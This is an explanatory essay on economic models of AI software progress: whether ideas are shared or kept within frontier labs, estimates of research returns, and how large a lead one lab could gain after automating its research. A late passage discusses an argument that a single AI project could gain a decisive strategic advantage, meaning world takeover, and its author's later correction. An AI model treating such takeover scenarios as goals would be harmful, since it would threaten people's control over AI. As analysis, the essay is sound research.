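# Shared Ideas and Lab-Specific Knowledge in Models of AI Software Progress

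## Ideas, know-how and the equation for software progress

AI software progress is improvement in AI that does not come from more or better chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), it includes advances in the data, algorithms, code and working processes that developers use. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability. If the computing power needed halves, the software has improved twofold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, surveyed existing estimates and arrived at a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

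Much of this work happens inside frontier labs, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable models. The labs publish some of what they learn and keep the rest to themselves. Economists who model software progress mostly use an equation from growth theory that was written for whole economies, where ideas eventually spread. How far ideas spread between AI labs is much less clear. This has begun to matter a great deal because the labs are handing more of their research to AI systems, and a lab whose research speeds up may pull ahead of its rivals or may speed them up too.

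### Rivalry and excludability

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) bases a theory of growth on two properties of goods that are easy to confuse. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A chip is rival because it cannot run another lab's training job while it is running the first lab's. An idea is nonrival because any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a million office workers, who need a million computers but can all use the same spreadsheet program, which only has to be written once.

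A nonrival good can still be excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. Whether a good is rival depends on the kind of thing it is, whereas excludability also depends on the law and on what the owner does to protect it. Romer's example is program code, which costs almost nothing to copy but which an owner can deny to others through copyright or encryption. An owner can also exclude others through secrecy.

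Two ideas from AI show the difference. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design built around attention, an operation that lets a model weigh the parts of a text against one another. Anyone who reads the paper can write the code. A lab might also develop a recipe for training data that specifies which sources to use, what to filter out, how to mix the rest and in what order to train on it. Many labs could use that recipe at the same time, so it is as nonrival as attention, but other labs don't have it because the lab that developed it has kept it secret.

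Romer's theory treats a design as excludable in production but completely open in research. The owner of a patent on a widget can stop other firms from making the widget, but not from reading the patent and learning something that helps them design a different product. An unpublished data recipe does not fit this scheme, because rivals would want it for research but can neither use it nor learn from it.

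### The law of motion

Most models of AI software progress share one equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general. Write S for the software level, meaning how much capability a lab gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and R for research effort. Then

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

The left side is how fast the software level is rising. This depends on current research effort, *R*, and the level already reached, while the constant *a* measures how productive research is. *R* combines several inputs into one number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines human researchers, AI systems doing research and computing power for experiments in this way, so that the historical record of human effort can serve as a guide to what AI effort will achieve.

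The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for how crowding reduces the returns to parallel effort. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect, a term from economics.

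The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives the proportional growth rate, a R^λ S^(−β). If effort stays constant and β = 1, the growth rate halves each time the software level doubles. Jones reports that the density of transistors on a computer chip grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. With λ set at 1, this implies a β of only about 0.2, because the increase in effort was spread over some twenty doublings of density. A model with positive β is called semi-endogenous, and steady progress in such a model requires ever more research.

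The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, measures the returns to software research, meaning the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This reading is exact only when effort has been growing at a steady exponential rate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain that effort is counted cumulatively because today's technology depends on all the research done so far, and doubling the staff overnight does not double that total. Ord's paper instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β.

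That point matters once AI systems do all the research. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, and if AI labour grows in proportion to S and R consists only of AI labour, then R is also proportional to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so as software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

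Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of the software level raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the following three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. But a λ above 1 is odd, since crowding should push it below 1. If λ is halved to 0.70 and β stays the same, r falls to about 0.69. The doublings then take 4.5, 5.6, 6.9 and 8.6 months, so software keeps improving but ever more slowly, even with fully automated research.

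Neither series is a forecast. Taken literally, the accelerating one reaches an infinite software level after about 19 months, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes such a model holds all the way. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that labour grows in step with S. That assumption is natural if better software means running more copies of the same AI researcher on the same chips, but Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable where better software means a more capable researcher. Computing power for experiments does not grow with S, so if experiments are hard to replace with thinking, R will lag behind.

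### An equation without a lab in it

The equation has one S and one R, with no index for the lab. This is harmless when the equation describes the whole world. Applying it to a smaller unit is a modelling choice, and Jones warns against making it carelessly, because nobody believes that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through the ideas of its own researchers. A lab may be in the same position. Its engineers read other labs' papers, it hires other labs' staff, and its software improves partly through research that others paid for, which economists call a spillover.

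Romer begins with a single researcher, j, whose output of new designs depends on A_j, the portion of the existing stock of knowledge that j can access. Romer then assumes that everyone engaged in research has free access to the whole stock, A. With A in place of A_j, the model sums output across researchers and uses a single stock of ideas from there on. Romer grants that one could make other assumptions about secrecy and property rights, and justifies this one by nonrivalry, since all researchers *can* draw on the same stock at once. But nonrivalry shows only that free access is feasible, and A cannot replace A_j where labs keep secrets.

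A few writers on AI keep an index on the software level. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as A_it, which at least allows it to differ between developers.

The same doubt applies to R. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) ask whether the research input to a chess engine is the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. They point out that in a young field the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one. In a hypothetical case, software improves threefold a year while one lab's research effort triples and the whole field's doubles. In steady growth, r is the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R, so r is 1, the threshold for acceleration, if R is the lab's effort, and about 1.6 if R is the field's.

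If each lab has its own S, there are two ways to measure how far ahead the leader is. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The capability lead is the ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's at one moment. The capability lead can grow even when the time lead stays the same. If a follower travels the leader's path three months behind, and software doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's level is about 1.6 times the follower's. If both labs progress ten times faster and the follower is still three months behind, the ratio is about 100. Ord has this in mind when he warns that self-improving AI would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

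### What one lab knows and another does not

The most familiar kind of lab-specific knowledge is algorithms, such as network designs, training methods and ways to run a model more cheaply. Many can be written as a few equations, and a competent rival who hears the main idea may be able to work out the rest.

Epoch AI argues that most recent software gains could come from better data, as developers moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic material, though it concedes that the numbers may not fully add up. Data is harder to pick up from a rumour than an idea is, because learning that a rival filters its training text is of little use without the filters.

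Lab-specific knowledge also includes negative results. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. A lab that has run the large experiment knows which ideas to drop, but rivals that read the same promising small-scale result may pay to repeat the large experiment themselves.

Infrastructure means the code and routines that keep thousands of chips working on one training run, recover from failures, and queue and score experiments. Chan and colleagues remark that AI companies have unmatched data on and expertise in their own workflows. Like all code, infrastructure code is nonrival, but much of it suits one company's chips and systems, and a competitor that obtained a copy might have to rewrite a good part of it.

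Tacit skill differs from the others because it is rival. Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add. Copying a design takes almost no resources, whereas teaching a second person to add takes as much as teaching the first, and each person can work in only one place at a time. An engineer's sense of when a training run is going wrong is also rival. If the engineer moves to a competitor, the old employer loses the skill, whereas it would keep a document that somebody copied. Automated research could change this, because what an AI system has learned is stored in a file that its owner can load onto as many chips as it has. A skill that was rival in a person would then be nonrival within the lab, though other labs still couldn't use it unless the file leaked.

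Labs still need scarce resources to use published ideas. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of a new antibiotic. Everyone may have the instructions, but each batch still takes scarce ingredients, expert chemists and a laboratory. In AI, the scarce resources are chips and people who know how to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of released models, while the other 90% went into experiments. They report similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. The 90% includes both searching for new ideas and checking borrowed ones, so it doesn't show how much computing power adoption alone requires. It does suggest that a lab with a published paper but no spare chips is still far from having a working model.

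An idea can also help one lab more than another. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much computation. Two labs could read the same paper on the same day and end up with different software levels because one trains larger models. So the leakage delay, the time between one lab's discovery and a rival's ability to use it, includes both the months before the rival learns of the idea and the months it spends getting the idea to work.

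Romer recalls an older model that suits the question of whether a frontier lab's S is mostly common property or mostly its own. In 1979 the economist Zvi Griliches modeled a firm's output as depending on two stocks of knowledge, one that the firm could keep to itself and one that it could not. An AI lab's knowledge keeps moving from the private stock to the common one, as when a training method that is secret in January is published in June. How much a lab has to itself at any moment therefore depends on how fast it makes discoveries compared with how fast they get out.

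## What existing models assume about whose ideas count

Griliches gave each firm two stocks of knowledge, one private and one common. Models of AI software progress nearly always have a single stock, which some modellers treat as belonging to a whole research field and others to a single company. Either choice can be reasonable, but problems arise when a modeller estimates r for a field and then uses it to simulate a company, because research effort may have grown at quite different rates in the two.

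### Estimates from whole fields

Most of the models below take their values of r from Erdil and colleagues, who estimated it for five kinds of software. For four of these (computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and solvers for logical satisfiability problems), they measured research effort by the number of different people who published relevant work. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the software efficiency data for each of these four areas consist of one average growth rate. The team therefore began with a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed it using that rate, so it could not test how well the equation fits.

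Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published estimates of r for several fields in Eth and Davidson's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). For computer vision, the median is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Efficiency in this field means the computing power needed to train a network to recognise images at a given accuracy. The central estimates are 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for satisfiability.

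These estimates measure both research effort and efficiency gains across the whole field. A doctoral student's paper counts the same as one from Google, and any of the authors might have contributed to the gain in efficiency. The estimates don't distinguish between labs, which isn't a problem as long as every author can read the others' work. But the count leaves out researchers who don't publish, so it measures effort poorly in a field whose leading groups keep most of their results private.

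The fifth estimate, for the open-source chess engine Stockfish, is closer to a lab-level figure. Its input is the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes to this one program, and its output is the strength of the same program, converted into an equivalent saving in computation. Here r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and Epoch AI gives this estimate the most weight because the data are much better. The value may be low because the input is narrow, or because chess engines differ from image recognition. Stockfish also benefited from research by people other than its developers. Erdil and colleagues point to a jump in its efficiency in 2020, when the developers brought in methods based on neural networks. The count of tests includes the work of fitting those methods into Stockfish, but not the decades of research elsewhere that produced neural networks.

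Eth and Davidson ask whether progress would keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips once AI systems could do all AI research. They define such a system as one that could replace any remote research worker at the companies that advance the state of the art. However, they measure past research effort by the number of researchers in the field. They estimate that the world has perhaps hundreds of thousands of AI software researchers, the vast majority of whom do not work on state-of-the-art capabilities. They also warn that a different count of researchers might suit the computer vision estimate better, but they do not calculate what r would then be.

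One of their own rough estimates counts an even wider group of people. The median family of algorithms, in AI and outside it, became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise treating this estimate with great caution, and its measure of input is certainly too broad, since most programmers never try to improve an algorithm. Their overall best guess is an r between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

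Halperin, Davidson, Houlden and Korinek investigate whether an intelligence explosion would also cause an explosion in economic output, according to Whitfill and Wu. This question concerns a whole economy rather than a research field, and work on such questions usually starts from a single aggregate stock of ideas.

### One company's researchers, one field's returns

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden treat the field and a single company as one, with no rivals in the equations. They imagine an AI developer that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which immediately raises the company's research labour 900-fold. After that, research labour grows in proportion to the software level, while computing power stays constant. Davidson and Houlden think it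 about 60% likely that progress would then accelerate, at least at first.

Whether it does depends on r. They start from the 1.4 that Epoch AI found for computer vision and double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models. They raise it to 4 for improvements that come after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because past researchers could pick up easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns that worsen as software nears its limits. None of these adjustments accounts for moving from everyone who publishes on computer vision to the staff of one company.

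Because each adjustment in effect multiplies the running figure, any error this omission causes in the initial 1.4 changes the final 1.2 in the same proportion. If the right measure of a company's effort grew 1.2 times as fast as the author count, the median r would be 1.0, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down.

The choice of unit also affects how sharply progress speeds up on the day the company automates. Davidson and Houlden assume an exponent of 0.3 on extra researchers working in parallel, so 900 times the labour would make progress 7.7 times as fast, close to their median of an eightfold jump. If the company employs 1,000 of the field's 300,000 researchers, automation replaces them with the equivalent of 900,000, and the field's total rises to about 1.2 million. With the same exponent, this fourfold increase makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.

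The figure of 1.5 is surely too low, because researchers at a frontier lab contribute more to the frontier than the average author does, and Davidson and Houlden treat faster thinking as more valuable than additional researchers. But an r estimated from a whole field should be applied to the whole field's effort, which rises 900-fold only if every other group automates at the same time.

A thought experiment in the same report is similarly ambiguous. To judge how much AI labour would help, Davidson and Houlden ask readers to imagine frontier labs with 30 times fewer researchers, who also think 30 times more slowly. If this happened to all the labs, progress would presumably slow a great deal. If it happened to only one, that lab would presumably slow less, because its researchers could still read everyone else's papers.

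### Models built around one project

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this particular mismatch. It models an "AGI project", a company trying to build AI that can do almost everything people can, using projections of the leading project's computing power and human workforce. Research effort combines the rate at which the project's coders and chips get through experiments with research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI systems first take over the coding and later supply the taste as well.

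A reader who discussed the model with its authors posted a summary of its equations, in which one company's effort drives the software level through the usual law of motion and no other company appears. Effort and software therefore belong to the same organisation, so everything the leader learned from outside looks like the product of its own staff and chips. In the median case, with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, though in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter. Both results depend on how fast ideas get harder to find, and a modeller who overlooks what the leader borrowed will misjudge that rate too.

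*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same circle by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), does include rivals and assumes they are three to nine months behind a fictional leader called OpenBrain. When the new model came out, Kokotajlo no longer expected any one company to have so large a lead. About three months later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the model, reported that his median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast still concerned a single company, because the milestone is defined as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI.

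Whitfill and Wu come closest to a lab-level account. In their equation, each lab has its own algorithms, staff and computing power for research, and its algorithms improve only through its own work. They use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They allow for constant differences in productivity between the labs, which accounts for a permanent advantage in know-how, but not for one that grows, or that shrinks as the know-how leaks to other labs.

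Whitfill and Wu's panel cannot be used to estimate r, however. They use it to estimate how easily a lab can replace computing power with labour, which they infer from how computing power per employee changes as wages rise relative to the price of chips. In their model, a lab's best mix of the two at a given moment does not depend on how good its algorithms are, so the estimate does not depend on whose ideas improved them. Labour and computing power replace each other easily in one version of the estimate, but hardly at all in the other, which uses the number of experiments near the scale of the lab's largest models.

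If they replace each other easily, software progress in this model accelerates only when r is above 1. Whitfill and Wu cite Erdil and colleagues for evidence on whether it is, so their model relies on a value of r from whole fields even though it gives each lab its own software level.

| Work | Whose research effort goes in | Whose software level comes out | Where other labs are |
|---|---|---|---|
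| Erdil and colleagues | Everyone who publishes in a field; for chess, tests on one program | The field's; for chess, that program's | Inside the field's total |
| Eth and Davidson | Researchers in the field | The state of the art | Inside the field's total |
| Davidson and Houlden | One company's AI researchers, with r from a field | The company's | Absent |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | The leading project's people, AI systems and chips | The leading project's | Absent |
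| Whitfill and Wu | Each lab's own staff and chips | Each lab's own | In the data, with no effect on one another |

### How r changes with the workforce

In steady growth, r is the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of software. Suppose software doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates for computer vision, and only the measure of effort changes. The doubling times for effort in the following table are hypothetical, and the one for the field was chosen to reproduce an r of 1.4. The last two columns apply Davidson and Houlden's adjustments and their exponent of 0.3 to show what would happen after full automation.

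| Effort counted | Effort doubles every | r | r after adjustments | Each software doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field's slowly growing workforce | 12.6 months | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3% shorter |
| A lab growing as fast as its software | 9 months | 1.0 | 0.86 | 4% longer |
| A lab growing faster than its software | 6 months | 0.67 | 0.57 | 17% longer |

Differences of a few per cent compound. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. An eightfold jump in speed would therefore make the first doubling after automation take about 11 days. Ten doublings later, if r stayed constant, a doubling would take about 8 days with the field's workforce as the input and about 54 days with the fast-growing lab's. In their full simulations, r falls as software improves, which would lengthen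 both times.

Doubling every six months would be very fast growth for a lab's staff but not for its computing power. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computation used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, or doubled about every five or six months. Whether a six-month doubling of research effort is fast therefore depends on whether that effort includes computing power, as well as on whose effort it is.

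Counting every author in the field distorts the estimate of r only if the frontier's share of authors changes, which Erdil and colleagues warn can happen in a young field. If that share had always been one in twenty, counting everyone would leave r unchanged, because r depends on growth rates.

### What outsiders contribute

Counting only the lab's own effort brings in a different error if part of its progress rests on other people's work. To see which way the error goes, add the research effort of outsiders, O, to the law of motion:

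dS/dt = a R^λ O^μ S^(1−β)

The exponent μ (mu) measures how much the lab's progress depends on outside research. If μ is zero, the equation is the familiar one. Writing g for a growth rate, steady growth requires

g_S / g_R = λ/β + (μ/β)(g_O / g_R)

A modeller gets the left side by dividing the growth of the lab's software by the growth of its own effort. The ratio λ/β is what the lab gets from its own effort alone. The remaining term is positive whenever outsiders contribute and their effort is growing, so the modeller overestimates λ/β.

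The lab whose effort doubles every six months has an apparent r of 0.67. If the outside field's effort doubles every 12.6 months, and each of those doublings adds half a doubling to the lab's software, the lab's own r is only about 0.43. This value applies if the lab automates alone, because its AI researchers multiply R but not O. If every group automated together and kept learning from the others, O would grow along with R, and the relevant value would be (λ+μ)/β, which is about 0.93.

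A simulation of one lab that automates alone can therefore overestimate the chance of runaway progress for two reasons. A field-wide r is too high for the lab if the lab's effort has grown faster than the field's. Counting outsiders' discoveries as the lab's own raises r further.

Other measurement problems bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If the newcomers to computer vision were less skilled than the people already there, effective effort grew more slowly than the number of authors, and the true r is above 1.4. A lab also got more from its effort than the public record implies if unpublished advances made its software improve faster than the record shows. Nobody has measured these effects for a frontier lab, so the sign of the total error is uncertain, although the sign of the outsiders' part is known.

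### Research that belongs to one product line

Economists already have growth models in which research mainly helps the product it is about. Philip Trammell explains their origin in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. In Romer's 1990 model, more research means faster growth, but the number of researchers has risen enormously over the past century while the growth rate has not. Jones's explanation was that ideas get harder to find. The competing explanation, which Trammell calls second-wave endogenous growth, is that a larger population develops more products. Each innovator needs a monopoly on an invention to recover its cost, so extra researchers start new product lines instead of working on existing ones. Effort per product stays the same, and each product keeps improving at the same steady rate. Alwyn Young published the first of these models in 1998, and Pietro Peretto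 published a later one in 2018.

The same idea applies to AI labs that keep secrets. Suppose that ten labs employ 1,000 equally good researchers each. If the labs share all their ideas, 10,000 researchers contribute to each lab's software. If each lab's research helps only that lab, only 1,000 do. In the second case, an eleventh lab of the same size would add 10% to the field's headcount without speeding up any other lab. A modeller who compared the field's progress with its headcount would conclude that ideas were getting harder to find, when only the number of labs doing the same work in private had changed.

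In this case the field-wide r is too low for a single lab. The direction of the error depends on how the field grew. If it grew mainly because a few labs expanded, the field-wide r is too high for those labs, since their effort grew faster than the total. It is too low when growth came mainly from new groups joining, because effort per group then grew more slowly than the total.

Economists have not settled a similar dispute about the economy as a whole. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) showed that even individual products needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate, which seems to favour Jones. But as Trammell reports, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2025) replied that entrepreneurs may drop a product once it becomes too hard to improve and replace it with one that is easier to improve. Trammell guesses that ideas becoming harder to find explains most of the fall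 in progress per researcher, but not all of it.

There is also a problem specific to product-line models, which Trammell discovered. If progress depends on research effort per product, society could put all its researchers to work on fewer products and make those improve faster and faster. In nearly all the published models, shrinking the range of products quickly enough would produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. Young's model avoids this because returns to research on any one product diminish extremely steeply, roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers.

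Trammell draws two possible lessons for automation. The first is that there may be a maximum rate at which any team, however large or brilliant, can improve a given product. Growth would still speed up after automation, because robots would build more robots at a rising rate, but the speedup might be fairly gradual. Such a ceiling would also limit how far one AI lab could pull away just by running more AI researchers. The second, which Trammell finds much less plausible, is that firms have wasted immense resources solving problems that others had already solved. In that case, automated researchers could bring very fast growth just by coordinating better, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of past generations.

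The idea of wasted effort may be less far-fetched for AI labs than for the economy as a whole. A new kind of pencil at least gives shoppers more choice, whereas a second lab that repeats a secret experiment may add nothing. But Trammell writes about whole economies, and more ideas pass between labs than between these product lines.

### Why modellers keep a single stock

The best defence of a single stock of ideas is that the data do not support a finer model. In computer vision there is one growth rate for software and one series for authors. A model with a private and a common stock would need at least one more parameter, and no observation is available to estimate it. Erdil and colleagues would like to use whichever measure of research effort best explains the path of software efficiency, but they report that often no measure explains it significantly better than assuming that research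 effort has no effect.

They also recall that Bloom and colleagues gave up on a study of the falling price of light because they could not decide which research to count. Better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

Lab-level data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had to use headcounts that mix researchers with product and operations staff. For computing power, they took a report that OpenAI spent one third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab and year. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power that year went into experiments. The size of the ratio doesn't affect their baseline result if it was constant, but they acknowledge that large changes in it could have distorted both of their estimates. They also had no measure of each lab's software level, which is needed to estimate a lab's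 r.

The other reason is simplicity. Giving every lab its own software level adds an equation for each lab, plus assumptions about what passes between them. A reader has complained about the number of parameters in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, even though it follows only one project. Epoch AI's GATE, a model of AI automation and its economic effects, does have an optional add-on for spillovers, which it calls positive externalities in R&D. Habit may also play a part. Trammell observes that researchers connected to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI, have almost always used semi-endogenous models, and worries that this is partly due to flukes, such as Jones's long-standing interest in AI.

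The assumption of a single stock of ideas also suits the period covered by the best-known estimate, which uses computer vision data from 2012 to 2022. Researchers could learn a great deal from published work in those years, including the 2017 transformer paper. The assumption is harder to defend for a company that automates its research and publishes little of what its AI systems find.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. Their range for r is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6, but a correction for the difference between a field and a lab would still matter because it would shift every value in the same direction. They spread their probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. If a lab's r were two thirds of the field's, the chance would fall to 40%.

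## How far one lab pulls ahead when ideas are shared, private or leaking

A model with a single stock of ideas can show whether automated research speeds up progress, but not which lab gains from it. For that, each lab needs its own software level, and the model needs a rule for what passes between them. Call the leader lab 1 and the follower lab 2, and write the law of motion once for each:

dS_i/dt = a R_i^λ S_i^(1−β)

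In the equation so far, each lab learns only from its own work. Sharing, leaks and outside research each change the equation differently, which also changes the gap between the labs.

The numbers below are illustrative and start from two of Forethought's assumptions: that software has recently doubled every three months, and that full automation would make progress eight times as fast. At the recent pace, a leader three months ahead has twice the follower's software level.

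### Labs that share everything

If both labs can use every idea as soon as either finds it, S_1 and S_2 are equal, and neither lab can lead in software, however much research it does. The labs differ only in computing power. A lab with three times the chips can run three times as many copies of the same AI system, or train a larger one.

When labs share all their ideas, automated research helps rivals as much as the lab that does it. Suppose there are ten equal labs and one uses automation to raise its research output tenfold. The field's output rises from 10 units to 19, so all ten labs progress 1.9 times as fast, including the nine that automated nothing.

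This result holds only if every lab can use the same idea equally well and equally soon. It fails for methods, such as the transformer, that work better in larger training runs.

### Labs that keep everything

Now suppose that neither lab learns anything from the other, that both have the same fixed number of chips, and that AI systems do all the research. Research effort is then proportional to the software level, and the law of motion becomes

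dS_i/dt = c S_i^(1+λ−β)

with the same constant c for both labs. Neither the date nor the other lab appears on the right-hand side, so a lab's speed depends only on the level it has reached. The follower repeats the leader's path exactly, but later. If it starts three months behind, it stays three months behind, whatever the values of λ and β.

The capability lead is the leader's growth over those three months. Before automation, it is 2x. Once automated research makes the leader eight times as fast, its software doubles every 11 days. It completes eight doublings before the follower reaches the level at which automation began. By then the leader's software level is 2^8, or 256, times the follower's, although the time lead is still three months.

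What happens after that depends on r. The table covers three values of r, each held constant, and keeps the exponent for parallel effort at 0.3.

| r after automation | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Capability lead 3 months after the leader automates | Capability lead after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 580x | 12,000x |
| 1.0 | The same | 256x | 256x |
| 0.86 | 4% longer | 140x | 53x |

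When r is above 1, the capability lead grows faster and faster. Taking the model literally, the leader reaches an infinite software level after 11 months if r is 1.2. When r is below 1, the lead shrinks, in this example to about 17x after a year. The follower stays three months behind in both cases. Since r probably falls as software approaches its limits, a lead could grow rapidly at first and shrink later.

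A constant time lead is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous or valuable the lead is. A three-month lead could mean a slightly better product or a system that rivals could not compete with at all.

The time lead stays constant only if both labs move at the same speed when they reach the same level. A follower with fewer chips would fall further behind, and one that could buy the leader's AI systems and use them for research would catch up.

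### Secrets that last for a month

Few secrets last forever. Suppose that the follower can use each of the leader's discoveries after a fixed leakage delay, d. The follower's software level can then never be lower than the level the leader had d months ago:

S_2(t) ≥ S_1(t − d)

This caps the time lead at d, and it caps the capability lead at whatever growth the leader achieves during the delay.

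| Leakage delay | Largest capability lead when software doubles every 3 months | Largest capability lead when it doubles every 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1x | 2.3x |
| One month | 1.3x | 6.3x |
| Three months | 2x | 256x |
| Six months | 4x | 65,536x |

A one-month delay in ideas reaching the follower barely matters at the recent pace of progress. With automated research, the same delay allows the leader an advantage of about 6x, which is large but far below the 256x that a three-month lead would bring. Ideas would have to reach the follower within 11 days to limit the leader's advantage to 2x after automation.

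The cap can also rise over time. If r is 1.2, the leader grows about sevenfold in the first month after automation and 38-fold in the sixth, so a one-month delay allows an ever larger capability lead. The cap stays constant only if the leader's growth rate does, or if leaks speed up along with research. It applies only to ideas that leak. Discoveries that the follower never obtains, and cannot make for itself, accumulate as they would if both labs kept all their ideas private. The follower also needs enough chips to use the leaked ideas.

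### When most ideas come from outside

A lab usually gets ideas both from its own research and from outside. Suppose a lab finds 10 useful ideas a year itself and takes another 90 from published work, new staff and other labs. If it then automates its research and finds 100 a year itself, while still taking 90 from outside, its total rises from 100 to 190 and it progresses only 1.9 times as fast.

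More generally, if a share s of a lab's new ideas comes from in-house research and the lab multiplies its in-house output by k, its overall speed-up is

1 + s(k − 1)

A tenfold increase in in-house output would make progress 3.7 times as fast for a lab that finds 30% of its ideas itself, and 5.5 times as fast for one that finds half. The lab that starts at 10% would have to multiply its output 71-fold to progress eight times as fast.

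The figure of 1.9 is the same as for the ten labs that share everything, because in both cases the lab that automates contributes a tenth of the ideas it uses. The leader's own speed-up is the same whether or not it publishes its results, but its rivals speed up only if it does.

Outside ideas also protect rivals less as the lab's own output grows. After the tenfold increase, more than half of the lab's new ideas are its own. If it then doubles its in-house output, its total rises from 190 to 290, a factor of about 1.5.

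The calculation adds outside and in-house ideas together, which treats them as substitutes. They might instead be complements, with outside work making each in-house experiment more productive. The earlier version of the law of motion assumes this by multiplying the lab's effort by that of outsiders. In that version, with λ at 1, a lab that increased its effort tenfold would at first progress ten times as fast, however much it relied on outside work. Nobody has established which form fits frontier labs better, and the choice changes the estimated speed-up by a factor of five.

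### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked through much of this with a simpler model in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He got an important step wrong and then corrected it. He was replying to people who thought AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. They argued that no project could pull far ahead in such a world, because it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

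In Kokotajlo's model, several projects each produce innovations and decide whether to publish them. Every project can use its own private innovations and all the public ones. The project with the most private innovations therefore has more to work with than any other, even if the rest of the world finds far more in total. It also adds private innovations slightly faster, so the gap grows.

Kokotajlo thought that a country 30 years ahead of the rest during the Industrial Revolution would have had a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could have taken over the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He considered leads of that size fairly common in technology and put the chance that one AI project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

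Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than one AI project. He also did not expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times more frequent because research had sped up, since people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. On his view, the leakage delay would stay roughly fixed while the leader grew more during it.

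In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the central step of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead measured in private ideas with one measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to keep a three-year lead.

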